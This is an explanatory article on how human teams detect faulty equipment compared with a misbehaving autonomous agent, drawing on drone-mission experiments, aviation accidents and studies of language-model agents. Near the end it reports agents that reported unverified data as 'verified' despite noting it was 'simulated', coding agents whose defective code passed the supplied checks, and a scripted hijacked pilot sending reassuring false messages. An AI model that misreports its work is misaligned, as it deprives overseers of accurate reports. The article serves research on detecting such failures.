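# Automation failures and autonomy failures: how human teams detect and respond to faulty machines

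## The simulated drone mission in which the two kinds of failure were compared

An automation failure is a fault in equipment that a team uses, such as a display that loses its data. An autonomy failure is a fault in how an autonomous agent acts, where the agent is a machine that fills a role in the team and makes some decisions itself. For example, the agent may misread a message or act too early even though its equipment works. In the late 2010s, researchers at Arizona State University and partner universities introduced both kinds of failure into simulated drone missions. In one mission, the photographer lost the flight data showing the target's distance and direction and the time remaining. In another, the screens worked as usual, but the pilot, supposedly an AI, turned towards the next target before the photographer had taken the picture.

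Either fault could make the team miss a photograph, and a few typed messages could repair either one. But somebody first had to notice the fault, and a blank field on a screen is a different sort of clue from an aircraft flying smoothly to the wrong place. The difference matters outside the laboratory because designers are giving machines roles that used to belong to people. Grimm, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*, name urban search and rescue, uncrewed aircraft, cyberspace operations and self-driving vehicles as fields where teams of humans and machines are studied.

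### Automation, autonomy and the mixed team

The experimenters took their distinction between automation and autonomy from human-factors researcher David Kaber's 2018 framework. In that framework, automation is physical technology, including mechanical and computerised systems, that helps to carry out a process in a defined environment. Autonomy is "a state of being" that a mechanical agent has to the extent that it has some independence, discretion and ability to adapt to its surroundings. In a later talk, *Unmanned Systems Research and a Framework of Autonomous and Automated Agents*, Kaber (2026) says a designer must provide an agent that is viable in its context, governs itself in forming goals and performs its defined task independently. The pilot in the drone mission flew the aircraft independently enough, but the navigator chose the destinations, so the pilot's autonomy was modest by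 Kaber's standard.

A human pilot sets an autopilot's heading and altitude as routinely as a passenger picks a floor in a lift. The same pilot would probably recoil if asked to fly a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of a trusted wingman. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, use this contrast to argue that people relate to the two machines differently. The autopilot performs a rigid function that the pilot can easily check. To rely on the drone, the pilot has to give up some control and believe that it will help when the plan changes. Lyons and colleagues also admit that the boundary is debatable. Every machine runs on deterministic algorithms, so whether one counts as automation or autonomy depends partly on who is looking at it. In the drone experiments, the distinction depends on the machine's role in the team, with a status screen treated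 as equipment and the artificial pilot as a teammate.

A human-autonomy team has at least one person and one autonomous agent, with distinct roles that depend on each other. Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2019), in *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations*, expect such an agent to decide on its own actions, do its own part of the work, and take part in teamwork by communicating and coordinating with the others. Many of the failures in the drone missions were designed to occur in this teamwork.

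### Three roles and one photograph

The testbed simulates the ground station of a remotely piloted aircraft. Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, count ten major studies in its laboratory since 1997, so the task was well established before the researchers began introducing failures deliberately. In each 40-minute mission, the team flies from waypoint to waypoint, takes reconnaissance photographs of the 11 to 20 that are targets, and tries to minimize warnings and alarms. Each waypoint has limits on altitude and airspeed and an effective radius, which is how close the aircraft must come for a photograph to count.

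Three team members share the work. The navigator has the map and the list of restrictions, and draws up the flight plan. The pilot controls altitude, heading and airspeed, and manages fuel, landing gear and flaps. The photographer chooses the camera and its settings, takes the picture and judges it against a folder of good examples. Each has a screen for their role's controls, a screen that shows the state of the aircraft, and a chat window, which is their only way to communicate. None of them has all the information needed to take a photograph.

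A good photograph depends on a sequence of messages, which the researchers call information, negotiation and feedback. Suppose the next target is a waypoint named H-area. The navigator first gives the pilot the information that H-area is a target with an effective radius of five miles, a required airspeed of 50 to 200 knots and no altitude restriction. If the camera settings call for more height, the photographer negotiates with the pilot, asking for a climb above 3,000 feet, and the two agree on an altitude and a speed. Once the aircraft is inside the radius and the picture is good, the photographer gives both teammates that feedback and the pilot can leave. Because the aircraft keeps moving, a correct message that arrives a minute late may be useless.

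The two faults from the opening example disrupt this sequence at different points. When the photographer's flight data vanish, the photographer has to get facts through the chat that would normally be on a screen. When the pilot leaves early, the negotiation has taken place, but the pilot behaves as though the feedback had also been given when it has not.

### A person in the part of a machine

Before the pretend artificial pilot, the US Air Force Research Laboratory built a real one in ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational). ACT-R is a software framework for modelling human thought in which a central store of if-then rules exchanges information with separate modules for vision, movement and memory. Cooke and colleagues report that the agent had 2,400 rules and a dictionary of 58,000 words, which made it one of the largest models of its kind. One component interpreted incoming messages,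 another composed replies, a third flew the aircraft, and a fourth kept track of the situation so that the others could act in context.

In 120 test runs with simple programs as its teammates, the agent scored 889 out of 1,000 as pilot, compared with an average of 767 for human pilots. With two people as teammates, it averaged only 608. Technical problems account for some of that drop. In four missions the agent stopped interacting altogether, even when its teammates sent it well-formed messages on time. The agent was also weak at conversation. Cooke and colleagues warned participants that it would probably not understand "haere", a slip for "H-area", because the word looks so much like "here". They gave participants message templates rather than spend more time on the agent's language.

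In the experiment on failures, a trained experimenter played the pilot and imitated this agent. This is called the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden person plays a machine that the participants believe is real. Grimm and colleagues chose it so they could introduce autonomy failures in a controlled way without programming an agent to fail on cue. The real agent broke down at unpredictable moments, but the comparison required every team to face the same mistake at the same target.

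The experimenter followed a script in a separate room. The two participants shared another room, divided by a partition, and believed that their pilot was synthetic. *Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming* (Lematta, 2019) describes shortcomings that the script gave the pilot even when no failure was planned. The pilot did not confirm that it had understood messages, missed subtle signs of how its teammates were doing, and did not anticipate what they would need. Each participant had a cheat sheet with sample messages and advice to write plainly, put everything into a single message, and avoid cryptic abbreviations. One of the photographer's sample messages was a request to return to H-area after a missed photograph, which is roughly what the team would need to send if the pilot left too soon.

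The imitated agent dates from the 2010s and was not a large language model. It had a long dictionary but could reliably act on only a narrow range of messages. Participants therefore had to pick out failures in a pilot whose ordinary behaviour was already stiff and somewhat obtuse. People who work with a fluent present-day agent judge its failures against a different baseline.

A weakness of this method is that an autonomy failure in the experiment is a person pretending to misunderstand, and participants may have noticed the pretence. In an earlier study in the same laboratory, an ordinary participant played the pilot, and half of the teams were told that the pilot was synthetic. Cooke and colleagues afterwards asked the navigators and photographers on those teams whether they had ever suspected that the pilot was human, and 90% said yes. As Cooke and colleagues point out, the question was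 leading, and it may have created the suspicion it was meant to measure. Telling people that the pilot was synthetic also had some effect, because they rated it more highly as a teammate than people who were told it was human. A trained experimenter following a stilted script should be harder to recognise as human than an untrained participant chatting freely, but the 90% figure is a reason not to assume that participants believed the pilot was a machine.

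### Ten missions and two scores

Grimm and colleagues recruited 44 people aged 18 to 36 from the university and the surrounding area and formed 22 teams, each with a human navigator, a human photographer and the synthetic pilot. Demir and colleagues report 20 teams and 40 people for the same experiment. Lematta reports that the researchers dropped two teams from one analysis, one for a measurement error and one for extremely low performance. This would account for the difference, although nobody gives it as the reason.

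Each team flew four missions in one session and six in a second session one to two weeks later. The first session lasted about six hours and the second about seven, including breaks. Before the first mission, the participants had half an hour of slides and a half-hour practice flight, during which experimenters used a checklist to check that both participants could do their jobs. The participants saw their scores after each mission.

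Mission 1 contained no failures and served as a baseline. Each of the nine later missions contained one automation failure and one autonomy failure, each at a particular target, and the researchers rotated through three variants of each kind. In Mission 2, for instance, the photographer's flight data disappeared at the second target and the pilot failed to take in a message at the fourth. In the schedule that Grimm and colleagues print, the automation failure comes first in five missions and the autonomy failure in four, so teams were not always fresher for the same kind of failure. (Lematta's version differs in a few places.) Every team followed the same schedule, so teams had more practice when they faced a variant that came late, and the design cannot fully separate a variant's difficulty from the teams' experience.

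Mission 10 was harder than the rest, with 20 targets and a staged cyberattack near the end. In the attack, the pilot flew towards a known threat while sending messages to the contrary. Grimm and colleagues left the attack out of their statistical tests for this experiment because it happened only once.

The loss of the photographer's flight data was set to last 300 seconds, and the faults in the pilot's displays and all autonomy failures 420 seconds. Teams therefore had two minutes less to deal with the photographer's data loss than with an autonomy failure, which puts automation failures at a slight disadvantage in any overall comparison of the two kinds.

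Two scores record how a team fared at a target. The overcome score is 1 if the team solved the failure within its time limit, which in practice meant taking a good photograph of the affected target, and 0 otherwise. This score is easy to interpret but very coarse, because a team that never noticed the fault gets the same 0 as a team that noticed at once, argued about what to do and ran out of time.

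Target processing efficiency is finer. Every target starts at 1,000 points. The team loses one point for each second that the aircraft spends inside the effective radius, and a further 200 if the photograph is bad or missing:

efficiency = 1,000 − seconds inside the radius − 200 (if there is no good photograph)

A team that gets its photograph in 90 seconds scores 910, while a team that spends 90 seconds without getting it scores 710. The formula gives speed so much weight that, when the pilot leaves early, a team that misses the photograph can outscore one that gets it. If the aircraft flies on after 20 seconds inside the radius and nobody calls it back, the team scores 780. A team that notices, orders the pilot to return and gets the photograph after 300 seconds inside the radius scores only 700.

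## What counts as an automation failure and what counts as an autonomy failure

The experimenters classified failures by which part of the system had gone wrong. Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) give the fullest definitions in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*. They define an automation failure as a failure of the aircraft system, including its communication links and hardware, that affects what the team can find out or what the aircraft can do. An autonomy failure is a failure of the synthetic pilot, which can arise when it makes a decision, interprets a message or turns a message into action. Their training experiment, in which 30 teams received one of three kinds of training and then flew five missions, included a wider range of failures than the earlier ten-mission experiment.

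A failure counts as an autonomy failure only if the agent's own equipment works. If an agent piloting an aircraft loses its altitude readout and then flies at the wrong altitude, the team has an automation failure because the fault is in the readout, even if the humans notice only that the aircraft is being flown badly.

Both definitions also assume a standard that the machine has failed to meet. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, says that failure implies a drastically unmet expectation, and asks who sets the expectation and who judges whether the machine has met it. The standard for a display is clear, because an altitude field should show the altitude. The experimenters set a low standard for the pilot. In their ordinary script, the pilot waited 60 seconds before asking for information that a teammate had not sent, and they treated this as normal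 service. A participant used to quicker colleagues could reasonably have called the delay a fault.

### The failures in the drone missions

The table combines the failures from both experiments. Grimm and colleagues number them differently from Johnson and colleagues, so each has a descriptive name here. In every case the team also had to get a good photograph of the affected target.

| Failure | What breaks | What the humans see | What solves it |
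|---|---|---|---|
| Photographer's display loss (automation) | The photographer's readouts of waypoints, time, distance, bearing and course deviation | Blank fields on the photographer's screen | Teammates send the missing data by chat |
| Pilot's partial display loss (automation) | The pilot's readouts of altitude and airspeed | Messages in which the pilot asks for these figures | Teammates read the figures off their own screens and send them |
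| Pilot's severe display loss (automation) | The same readouts, plus time, distance and bearing to the target | Messages in which the pilot asks for the state of the aircraft | Teammates send the larger set of figures |
| Communication cut (automation) | The photographer's channel to the pilot, while the reverse channel still works | An error message whenever the photographer writes to the pilot | The photographer sends messages through the navigator |
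| Power-down (automation) | All six workstation screens, one after another | Screens that go dark in turn and later restart | The team realises that everyone is affected and agrees on the target's settings early |
| Repeated-question failure (autonomy, comprehension) | The pilot's understanding of a message | The pilot keeps asking for information that a teammate has already sent | Teammates repeat accurate information until the pilot takes it in |
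| Wrong-settings failure (autonomy, comprehension) | The pilot's understanding of the required altitude and airspeed | The aircraft flies at the wrong altitude or airspeed for the target | Teammates repeat the correct settings until the pilot applies them |
| Anticipation failure (autonomy) | The pilot's judgement of when to leave | The aircraft turns towards the next target before the photographer has a good picture | A teammate notices and orders the pilot back |
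| Hybrid failure (both) | The pilot's altitude and airspeed readouts, and its judgement of when to leave | Requests for figures and an early departure | Teammates send the figures and correct the early departure |
| Hijacking (disputed) | Control of the pilot, which an attacker has supposedly taken over | The aircraft heads for an enemy waypoint while the pilot's messages name the correct one | A teammate alerts Intelligence, an outside contact played by an experimenter, and the team returns to course |

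Grimm and colleagues write that during the pilot's partial display loss, the pilot also could not enter new altitude and airspeed values, which would make the failure a fault in the controls as well. Their remedy, getting the figures from teammates, deals only with the missing display.

The communication cut is clearly an equipment fault, but only the photographer gets the error message. The pilot's and navigator's links still work, so the pilot's only sign of the cut is the photographer's silence, and the navigator may not learn of it until the photographer asks for help.

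In the power-down, everyone eventually gets an unmistakable sign of the fault, but at different times. Over 330 seconds, the pilot, navigator and photographer lose their shared flight-information screens in that order, then their role-specific screens in the same order. The screens restart in reverse order. A navigator whose first screen has just gone dark could easily mistake this for a local problem. Johnson and colleagues include recognising that the fault affects everyone in the solution, because the photographer can still take the picture until the last screen goes dark.

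### Three questions behind one pair of labels

"Automation failure" and "autonomy failure" seem to answer three questions at once:

- Does the fault lie in the equipment or in the agent's conduct?
- Does it show itself as a fault, or must somebody infer it from what the machine does?
- What does the team have to do about it?

The photographer's display loss is clearly an automation failure, because the fault is in the equipment, blank fields reveal it, and teammates can supply the missing data. The anticipation failure is clearly an autonomy failure, because the fault is in the pilot's conduct, no warning appears, and somebody has to correct the pilot. In *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, Cooke extends this distinction to repairs in general. Teams worked around automation failures by passing each other the information they needed, but they could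 overcome autonomy failures only by "badgering" the pilot until it did as they asked.

The answers can differ, however. A fault in the equipment may be visible only through the agent's behavior, or the agent may misbehave because of something outside it.

### When the pilot asks for the altitude

Participants could not see the pilot's screen, so when its readouts failed, they learned of the fault only because the pilot started asking for the aircraft's altitude, airspeed and other data. Such requests were also the main sign of the repeated-question failure, and they could occur when nothing was wrong, because the ordinary script had the pilot ask for missing information.

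The humans can tell these cases apart by what the pilot asks for and what happens after they answer. A pilot without readouts asks about the current state of the aircraft, which it would normally read for itself, and it can use the answer. A pilot with a comprehension failure asks for something a teammate has already sent, such as the altitude required for the next target, and then asks again. The humans therefore have to remember what they have sent and notice whether "altitude" means the current one or the required one. Repetition is an imperfect clue because the aircraft's altitude changes, so a pilot without readouts has good reason to ask for it more than once.

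The pilot's display losses count as automation failures because of where the fault lies. If the classes were based on what the humans see, these losses would be grouped with the comprehension failures. In this testbed, confusing the two would do little harm at first, since sending the pilot a correct figure is a sensible response to both. It could matter more later, when the team has to decide whether to keep sending figures for the rest of the failure or to repeat one instruction until the pilot understands it.

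### Two faults at one target

Johnson and colleagues combined a partial loss of the pilot's display with an early departure and called the result a hybrid failure. They classed it separately and excluded it from their analysis of automation and autonomy failures. Grimm and colleagues consider a combination of faults more complex than a single fault, and they used the hybrid failure to see how teams handled greater complexity.

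A machine can have two faults at once, so the hybrid is not a serious objection to the distinction. It is more of a problem for scoring, because a single overcome score cannot show which fault caused a team to fail.

The experimenters scripted both faults, but outside such an experiment it may also be unclear whether there are two. Losing its airspeed reading might cause an agent to leave a target early. Cooke argues that failures often cascade through a system in this way, and that unexpected interactions make it hard to identify a single point of failure. One can test this by restoring the equipment and seeing whether the agent still leaves early. If it does, its conduct is also at fault. If it stays until the photographer is finished, the only fault was in the equipment, and the early departure was a consequence of it.

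### Who is at fault in a hijacking

The training experiment reused the staged cyberattack from the ten-mission experiment, and in the training experiment the attack lasted 600 seconds. *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams* (Demir, McNeese and colleagues, 2019) and *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* both treat this hijacking as a third condition, separate from automation and autonomy failures. Johnson and colleagues classify it as an autonomy failure, along with the two comprehension failures.

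There are reasons both to count a hijacking as an autonomy failure and to exclude it. Demir and colleagues describe an autonomy failure as abnormal behaviour by the agent, either incorrect actions or misinformation to its teammates, and a hijacked pilot agent does both. The navigator may be unable to tell it from a pilot agent that is badly confused about where it is going, so anyone who studies how people notice a misbehaving agent has reason to include hijackings.

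The cause and the remedy are different, though. An attacker controls the pilot, which has not misunderstood anything and would presumably fly properly again if the attacker went away. Repeating an instruction to it is of little use, so the scripted solution goes through an outside channel. In the repeated-question failure, the humans can tell from the pilot's messages that something is wrong. During the hijacking the messages are reassuring, and the humans have to believe the flight data instead.

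Misunderstandings and sabotage are better placed in separate categories when the aim is to explain or repair the fault. Combining them also affects the results. The autonomy class in the training experiment contains two misunderstandings and one act of sabotage, so its success rate mixes the ability to make a confused agent understand with the ability to recognise that an agent is no longer under the team's control.

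### A display with the wrong number

All the display failures in the two experiments removed information. A display can also fail by showing a number that is wrong but believable.

Suppose the photographer and the pilot have agreed to stay above 3,000 feet. The photographer's altitude field sticks at 3,200 while the aircraft descends to 2,600. No field is blank and no error message appears. The photographer takes a picture, finds it poor and starts to suspect the pilot. This is an automation failure, because the fault lies in the equipment, but it gives as little warning as an early departure. If only one workstation is affected, a quick comparison with the navigator's screen would expose the fault, but somebody has to think of making it.

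The consequences can be worse when a machine acts on the wrong number. Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had a system, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when the aircraft seemed to be in or close to a stall. According to Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, MCAS originally acted when the measured angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was above a threshold, the autopilot was off and the flaps were fully retracted. It then moved the trim towards nose-down for 8.5 seconds, and repeated this as long as the conditions held. In the accidents of October 2018 and March 2019, the angle-of-attack reading came from a failed sensor. *The Boeing 737 MAX 8 Crashes*, a paper on system safety, argues that the software carried out its requirements correctly, but that those requirements led to full nose-down trim after a sensor failure.

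The pilots thus experienced the equipment fault as an aircraft that kept doing the wrong thing. Van Paassen and colleagues report that the same instrument failures also set off many alarms, so the pilots were already diagnosing numerous problems when MCAS began to act. An explicit sign of trouble should normally speed up detection, but these alarms competed for attention with the most important fault.

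Van Paassen and colleagues also imagine a person watching the signal that MCAS received. It indicated a stall from the start of the flight, while the aircraft accelerated and climbed normally. A person who understood both the purpose of MCAS and how aircraft fly would conclude that the sensor had failed. The photographer with the stuck altitude field similarly needs to compare a plausible reading with everything else that is going on.

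### A bug underneath the agent

A software agent runs on computers, networks and other programs that its teammates never see. A bug in one of these can make the agent's answers worse, as has happened with language models, without making them slower or less fluent. Its teammates will then probably conclude that the agent has become careless or confused, which sounds like an autonomy failure, but an engineer who finds the bug will call it an equipment fault.

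The engineer has the better claim, because the definition of an autonomy failure requires the agent's equipment to work. But this stretches the definition of an automation failure a little, from equipment the team works through, such as a display, to equipment the agent runs on, such as a server. It seems reasonable to count both as equipment, provided that the agent itself is not counted too. The agent's rules and training are also software, and if every software error counted as an equipment fault, there would be no autonomy failures.

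The test used for the hybrid failure also applies here. The fault is in the agent's conduct if the same agent would still misread the message on working equipment, and in the equipment if the error disappears once engineers repair the server. Teammates can rarely run this test themselves, especially during a mission.

Qantas flight 72 is a comparable case from aviation. Van Paassen and colleagues explain that some data travelled through the aircraft's electronics with the wrong label, and that the resulting errors in angle-of-attack data were brief enough to get past the checks. They describe this as a basic error combined with a weakness in the algorithm's design. They also observe that an engineer may not consider sensors and actuators part of the automation proper, while operators regard any loss of support or erroneous behaviour as an automation failure. An operator and an engineer can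 therefore both have the facts right and still classify the same event differently.

### Other ways to sort the failures

Van Paassen and colleagues wrote their paper in response to a 2023 taxonomy by Skraaning and Jamieson, which separates isolated failures of automation components, failures in the interplay of equipment and logic, and breakdowns between people and automation. Slips by people and organisations form a separate group. Van Paassen and colleagues propose four classes of their own, based on mechanisms:

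- In a **basic failure**, something such as a sensor, a data link or a power supply stops working properly.
- In a **design-induced failure**, the machine works as its designers intended, but in a situation that they did not foresee.
- In a **coordination failure**, the machine and the people work from different information, or the machine acts in ways that people cannot easily follow.
- In a **systemic failure**, several automated functions interfere with each other or compete for the operator's attention.

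The drone failures do not fit neatly into this scheme. The display losses are basic failures. The anticipation failure looks like poor coordination, since the pilot acts as though the photographer has finished. The comprehension failures could count as coordination failures, or as design-induced failures if the designers did not foresee how teammates would phrase their messages. "Autonomy failure" therefore describes where in the team a problem appears, and several mechanisms can cause such a problem.

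A more recent scheme starts from the machine's output. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) ask designers to examine each point where a human and an autonomous system exchange information. For output that reaches a human, they ask how often it is acceptable, whether its errors follow a persistent pattern, and whether the same input always gives the same output. They also ask how much a small change in the input changes the output, how the system handles uncertainty, and how well it performs near the edge of the conditions it was built for. In their air traffic control example, an AI system recommends a landing sequence that keeps changing. Analysts first classify the output as unstable, then trace it to a cause.

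This order makes sense during design, when nobody knows what will break. It would also put a stuck altitude reading close to a pilot's mistaken report of the altitude, because both give the human the same wrong figure. However, Larwood and colleagues limit their method to problems that come with an autonomous system and leave ordinary equipment to established safety analysis. They therefore still rely on a boundary between autonomy problems and equipment problems, although they do not sort failures by it.

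Chiou doubts that any set of mutually exclusive categories will work and recommends labels that can overlap, partly out of concern about blame. After an accident, the term "automation failure" directs attention to how a company developed and tested its technology, while "human performance challenges" directs it to the operators and their training. With overlapping labels, the hybrid failure can have both labels, and a hijacking can count as a security breach that appears in the agent's behavior.

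### Which question supports the distinction

The location of the fault is the best basis for distinguishing automation failures from autonomy failures. It gives a stable answer when the pilot asks for data, treats the hybrid as two faults, and puts a wrong number in the same class as a blank field. Combined with the test of restoring the equipment, it can also classify a bug underneath the agent. The hijacking does not fit well in either class, but a third category covers it.

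How a fault shows itself cannot distinguish automation failures from autonomy failures, because equipment can fail silently and an agent could openly report that it has not understood a message. It may still matter more to the team's human members than which kind of failure occurred. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that the main job of human factors is to specify how an interface conveys what the automation is doing, including when the automation performs as designed but the result is unsafe.

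Repair is the weakest basis of the three because it depends heavily on what else the team can do. Johnson and colleagues note that only the synthetic pilot could control the flight path, so participants had to rely on it or give up. If the navigator could have taken the controls, a team could have worked around a confused pilot much as it worked around a severed chat channel. Researchers also disagree about which class is harder to repair. Johnson and colleagues say that autonomy failures required less complex coordination than automation failures, while Grimm and colleagues suggest that autonomy failures may have been more complex.

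Johnson and colleagues warn that they designed the clear division between the classes into their study, and that it may not generalise to settings where both kinds of failure occur together or in combination with others. The design also closely linked a fault's location to its appearance. Equipment faults at the humans' own workstations produced blank fields, dark screens or error messages, and none of the pilot's errors did. The only exceptions were the pilot's display losses. If teams did better with automation failures, it could be because people handle faulty equipment better than a faulty teammate, or because most of the equipment faults were easier to see.

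## Why a lost display is easier to recognise than a misbehaving agent

Demir and colleagues found that teams coped better with automation failures than with autonomy failures, and in 2019 they offered three possible explanations:

- Automation failures were more explicit, "since at least one team member interacted with other teammates".
- Autonomy failures took the humans longer to identify, because the agent's abnormal behaviour was less straightforward.
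- The humans trusted the agent too much and themselves too little, so they let the failure go on.

Demir and colleagues proposed all three explanations after seeing the result, so they are hypotheses, and they predict different things. If explicitness matters, a display that fails silently should give a team as much trouble as a pilot that leaves a target early. If identification is the slow step, teams should lose most of the time before anyone recognises the fault. If overtrust is the cause, some people should notice the odd behaviour promptly and still do nothing.

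A fault that is not explicit takes longer to identify. Demir and colleagues call automation failures explicit because the photographer asks for the missing figures, and the rest of the team then learns of the fault. This reason is a little surprising, since the blank field makes the fault explicit to the photographer before anyone types a word.

### The argument in premises

Put together, the two explanations make an argument with three premises:

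1. A blank field departs from a standard that everyone knows, and nothing in a normal flight empties it.
2. Odd behaviour has innocent readings. A pilot that turns away early may be making up for a delay or following a new plan from the navigator. The photographer may also have made a mistake, such as reporting a good picture too soon.
3. A single observation rarely separates a fault from these innocent readings, so people have to keep observing.

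People therefore take longer to recognise a misbehaving agent than a lost display. Even a perfectly rational teammate who was neither gullible nor timid would be slower, because the evidence of misbehaviour is weaker.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that, at any given target, there is a 2% chance of a fault. A blank field is 1,000 times likelier if there is a fault than if there is none, while an early departure is only 4 times likelier. These figures are invented, but Bayes' rule shows what would follow from them:

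odds of a fault after an observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The odds of a fault are the chance of a fault divided by the chance of no fault, so a 2% chance means odds of 0.02 / 0.98, or about 0.0204. A blank field has a likelihood ratio of 1,000, so one blank field raises the odds to 20.4, which is a chance of about 95%. An early departure has a likelihood ratio of 4, so one early departure raises the odds to only 0.082, which is a chance of about 8%.

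| What a teammate has observed | Chance of a fault, starting from 2% | Chance of a fault, starting from 9% |
|---|---|---|
| One blank field | 95% | 99% |
| One early departure | 8% | 29% |
| Two early departures | 25% | 62% |
| Three early departures | 57% | 86% |
| Five early departures | 95% | 99% |

If the teammate makes one observation every two minutes, the third comes six minutes into the seven allowed, which would leave one minute to bring the pilot back and take the picture. Even then, the teammate would think a fault only slightly more likely than not. The teammate would need to observe five early departures, which would take ten minutes, to have as much evidence of a fault as one blank field provides.

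The amount of evidence a person needs depends heavily on the starting chance. In the training experiment, each mission had 11 to 13 targets, and every mission after the first included one failure in which the pilot misbehaved. A participant who had worked this out would start from 8% or 9%. From 9%, two observations are enough to reach 62%, with three minutes left. Someone who overtrusts the agent and considers it almost infallible starts well below 2% and needs more evidence than the table shows.

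The calculation also assumes that each observation is independent evidence. If the navigator has changed the plan, that change explains every early departure, so the second and third should count for less. In the drone missions, the scripted early departure affected only one target, so later evidence would have to come from other signs, such as the aircraft failing to turn back.

### Explicitness as a design choice

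Not all equipment faults are as easy to recognise as a blank field, because an altitude field stuck on one value looks normal. Designers can make such a fault visible by having the display compare two sensors and flag a disagreement.

They can do something similar for an agent. Suppose the synthetic pilot had written "Photo complete, leaving H-area" before it turned. A photographer without a picture would have recognised the fault immediately, even though the message didn't mention one. Repeating each instruction before acting on it would also expose a misread altitude in time to correct it. Lyons and colleagues recommend that agents communicate their intent, for example by announcing which area they plan to deal with next, because this makes an opaque agent easier to follow.

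An agent sometimes reports an error outright. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors that language-model agents made while operating websites and desktop programs. The agents ran on older models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. In 553 cases, or 39%, the agent visibly recognised its error, by acknowledging it or making a correction aimed at it, and then recovered. Recognition typically came about one step after the error began. A person reading along would have had an early clue in these cases, but the agent repaired these faults without help. Another 678 errors were still unresolved when the recordings ended.

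The drone experiments could not separate how explicit a fault was from where it occurred, but a programming experiment comes closer. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a silent defect, meaning the code still passed the checks supplied with the task, and in the remaining two it had a visible defect, meaning the code failed them. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

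Participants readily identified the visible defects but resolved the silent ones in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where a silent defect remained, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Every defect was in the agent's work rather than the equipment, so this is good evidence that explicitness matters even when the fault's location stays the same.

This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, however. The silent defects involved less obvious requirements and unusual inputs, which may also have made them harder to find. Each failed check also came with a comment pointing out the problem, and participants could not hand over their code until the checks passed, whereas a mission continues when a drone leaves a target early.

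A visible defect seems to have made people more alert, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. In the terms of the worked example, an explicit fault may briefly raise people's estimate of the chance of another. The 11 tasks came from six participants, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

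### Faults that only one teammate can see

Teammates can draw different conclusions from the same behaviour. When the pilot leaves early, the photographer knows that there is no good picture yet. This rules out most innocent explanations, so the likelihood ratio for the photographer should be far above 4. The navigator sees the same turn on the flight display but may assume that the picture is finished, so a ratio of 4 might be too high for the navigator.

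Whether the second premise holds therefore depends on who is watching. An autonomy failure may be ambiguous to most of the team but obvious to one member, and then how quickly the team recognises it depends on whether that person is paying attention and speaks up. The same is true of some equipment faults, such as the communication cut, where only the photographer got the error message.

A photographer who loses the flight data has to ask teammates for them, so the team learns of the failure while doing the task. If the aircraft instead leaves early, the photographer can send a correction, but can also assume that the pilot has a reason and wait for the next target.

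Teams of language-model agents can have evidence of an error and still fail to act on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in 68 failed runs, 72% of the total, evidence contradicting the error was present before its consequences appeared. Agents acted on it in only 7 of those runs. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One agent that was supposed to verify the distances to some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

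Human teams may do better or worse than this, and anyone reading a log afterwards knows what to look for. Still, the 19 runs show that even an explicit remark about a problem does not guarantee that anyone will act on it.

### Watching, waiting and asking

Lyons and colleagues describe a cooperative game in which some agents trained to fly spacecraft learned to spin as they flew. The spinning may have been a side effect of how the game detected collisions. It looked inexplicable but did not stop a human partner from shooting at the target. A teammate who treated every strange movement as a fault would have raised many false alarms, which supports the second premise.

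A person may also have reason to wait when the odd behaviour really is an error. Of the errors that Duan and colleagues studied, 725, or just over half, resolved themselves. The median recovery took two steps in desktop tasks and three in web tasks, although the slowest took 78. A person who delays may therefore have recognised the error and decided to give the agent time to correct it. Waiting would be risky in the drone missions, because the aircraft keeps moving and the scripted pilot does not correct itself.

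The third premise is the weakest, since people can do more than watch. The photographer can ask the pilot why it is leaving, or tell it to return, without being 95% certain that it is misbehaving. A message takes a few seconds to type, while a missing photograph means losing 200 points, so even an 8% suspicion could justify sending one before the photographer is sure of the failure.

Asking the agent works less well when it has misunderstood something. A pilot that misread an instruction may confidently repeat the misreading, so the teammate needs other evidence, such as the flight display.

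Silent faults take longer to recognise, and the extra time helps only if it is spent looking for evidence that distinguishes the fault from normal behaviour. In the programming experiment, code with a silent defect passed the supplied checks just as correct code did, so running them again had a likelihood ratio of 1, and ten passes were no more informative than one. Participants who resolved a silent defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who did not. They also spent a larger share of that time without typing, possibly because they were reading the code or thinking through unusual cases. Some of those who missed the defect made checks that were too general to reveal it.

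### Whether transparency speeds up detection

If designers can choose how explicit an agent is, people should find it easier to catch errors when the agent shows its reasoning. Researchers call this quality agent transparency and have often tested it with tasks in which an automated adviser recommends one of two plans for uncrewed vehicles. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, an early experiment of this kind, participants worked at three levels of transparency, and the agent was wrong in three of the eight missions at each level.

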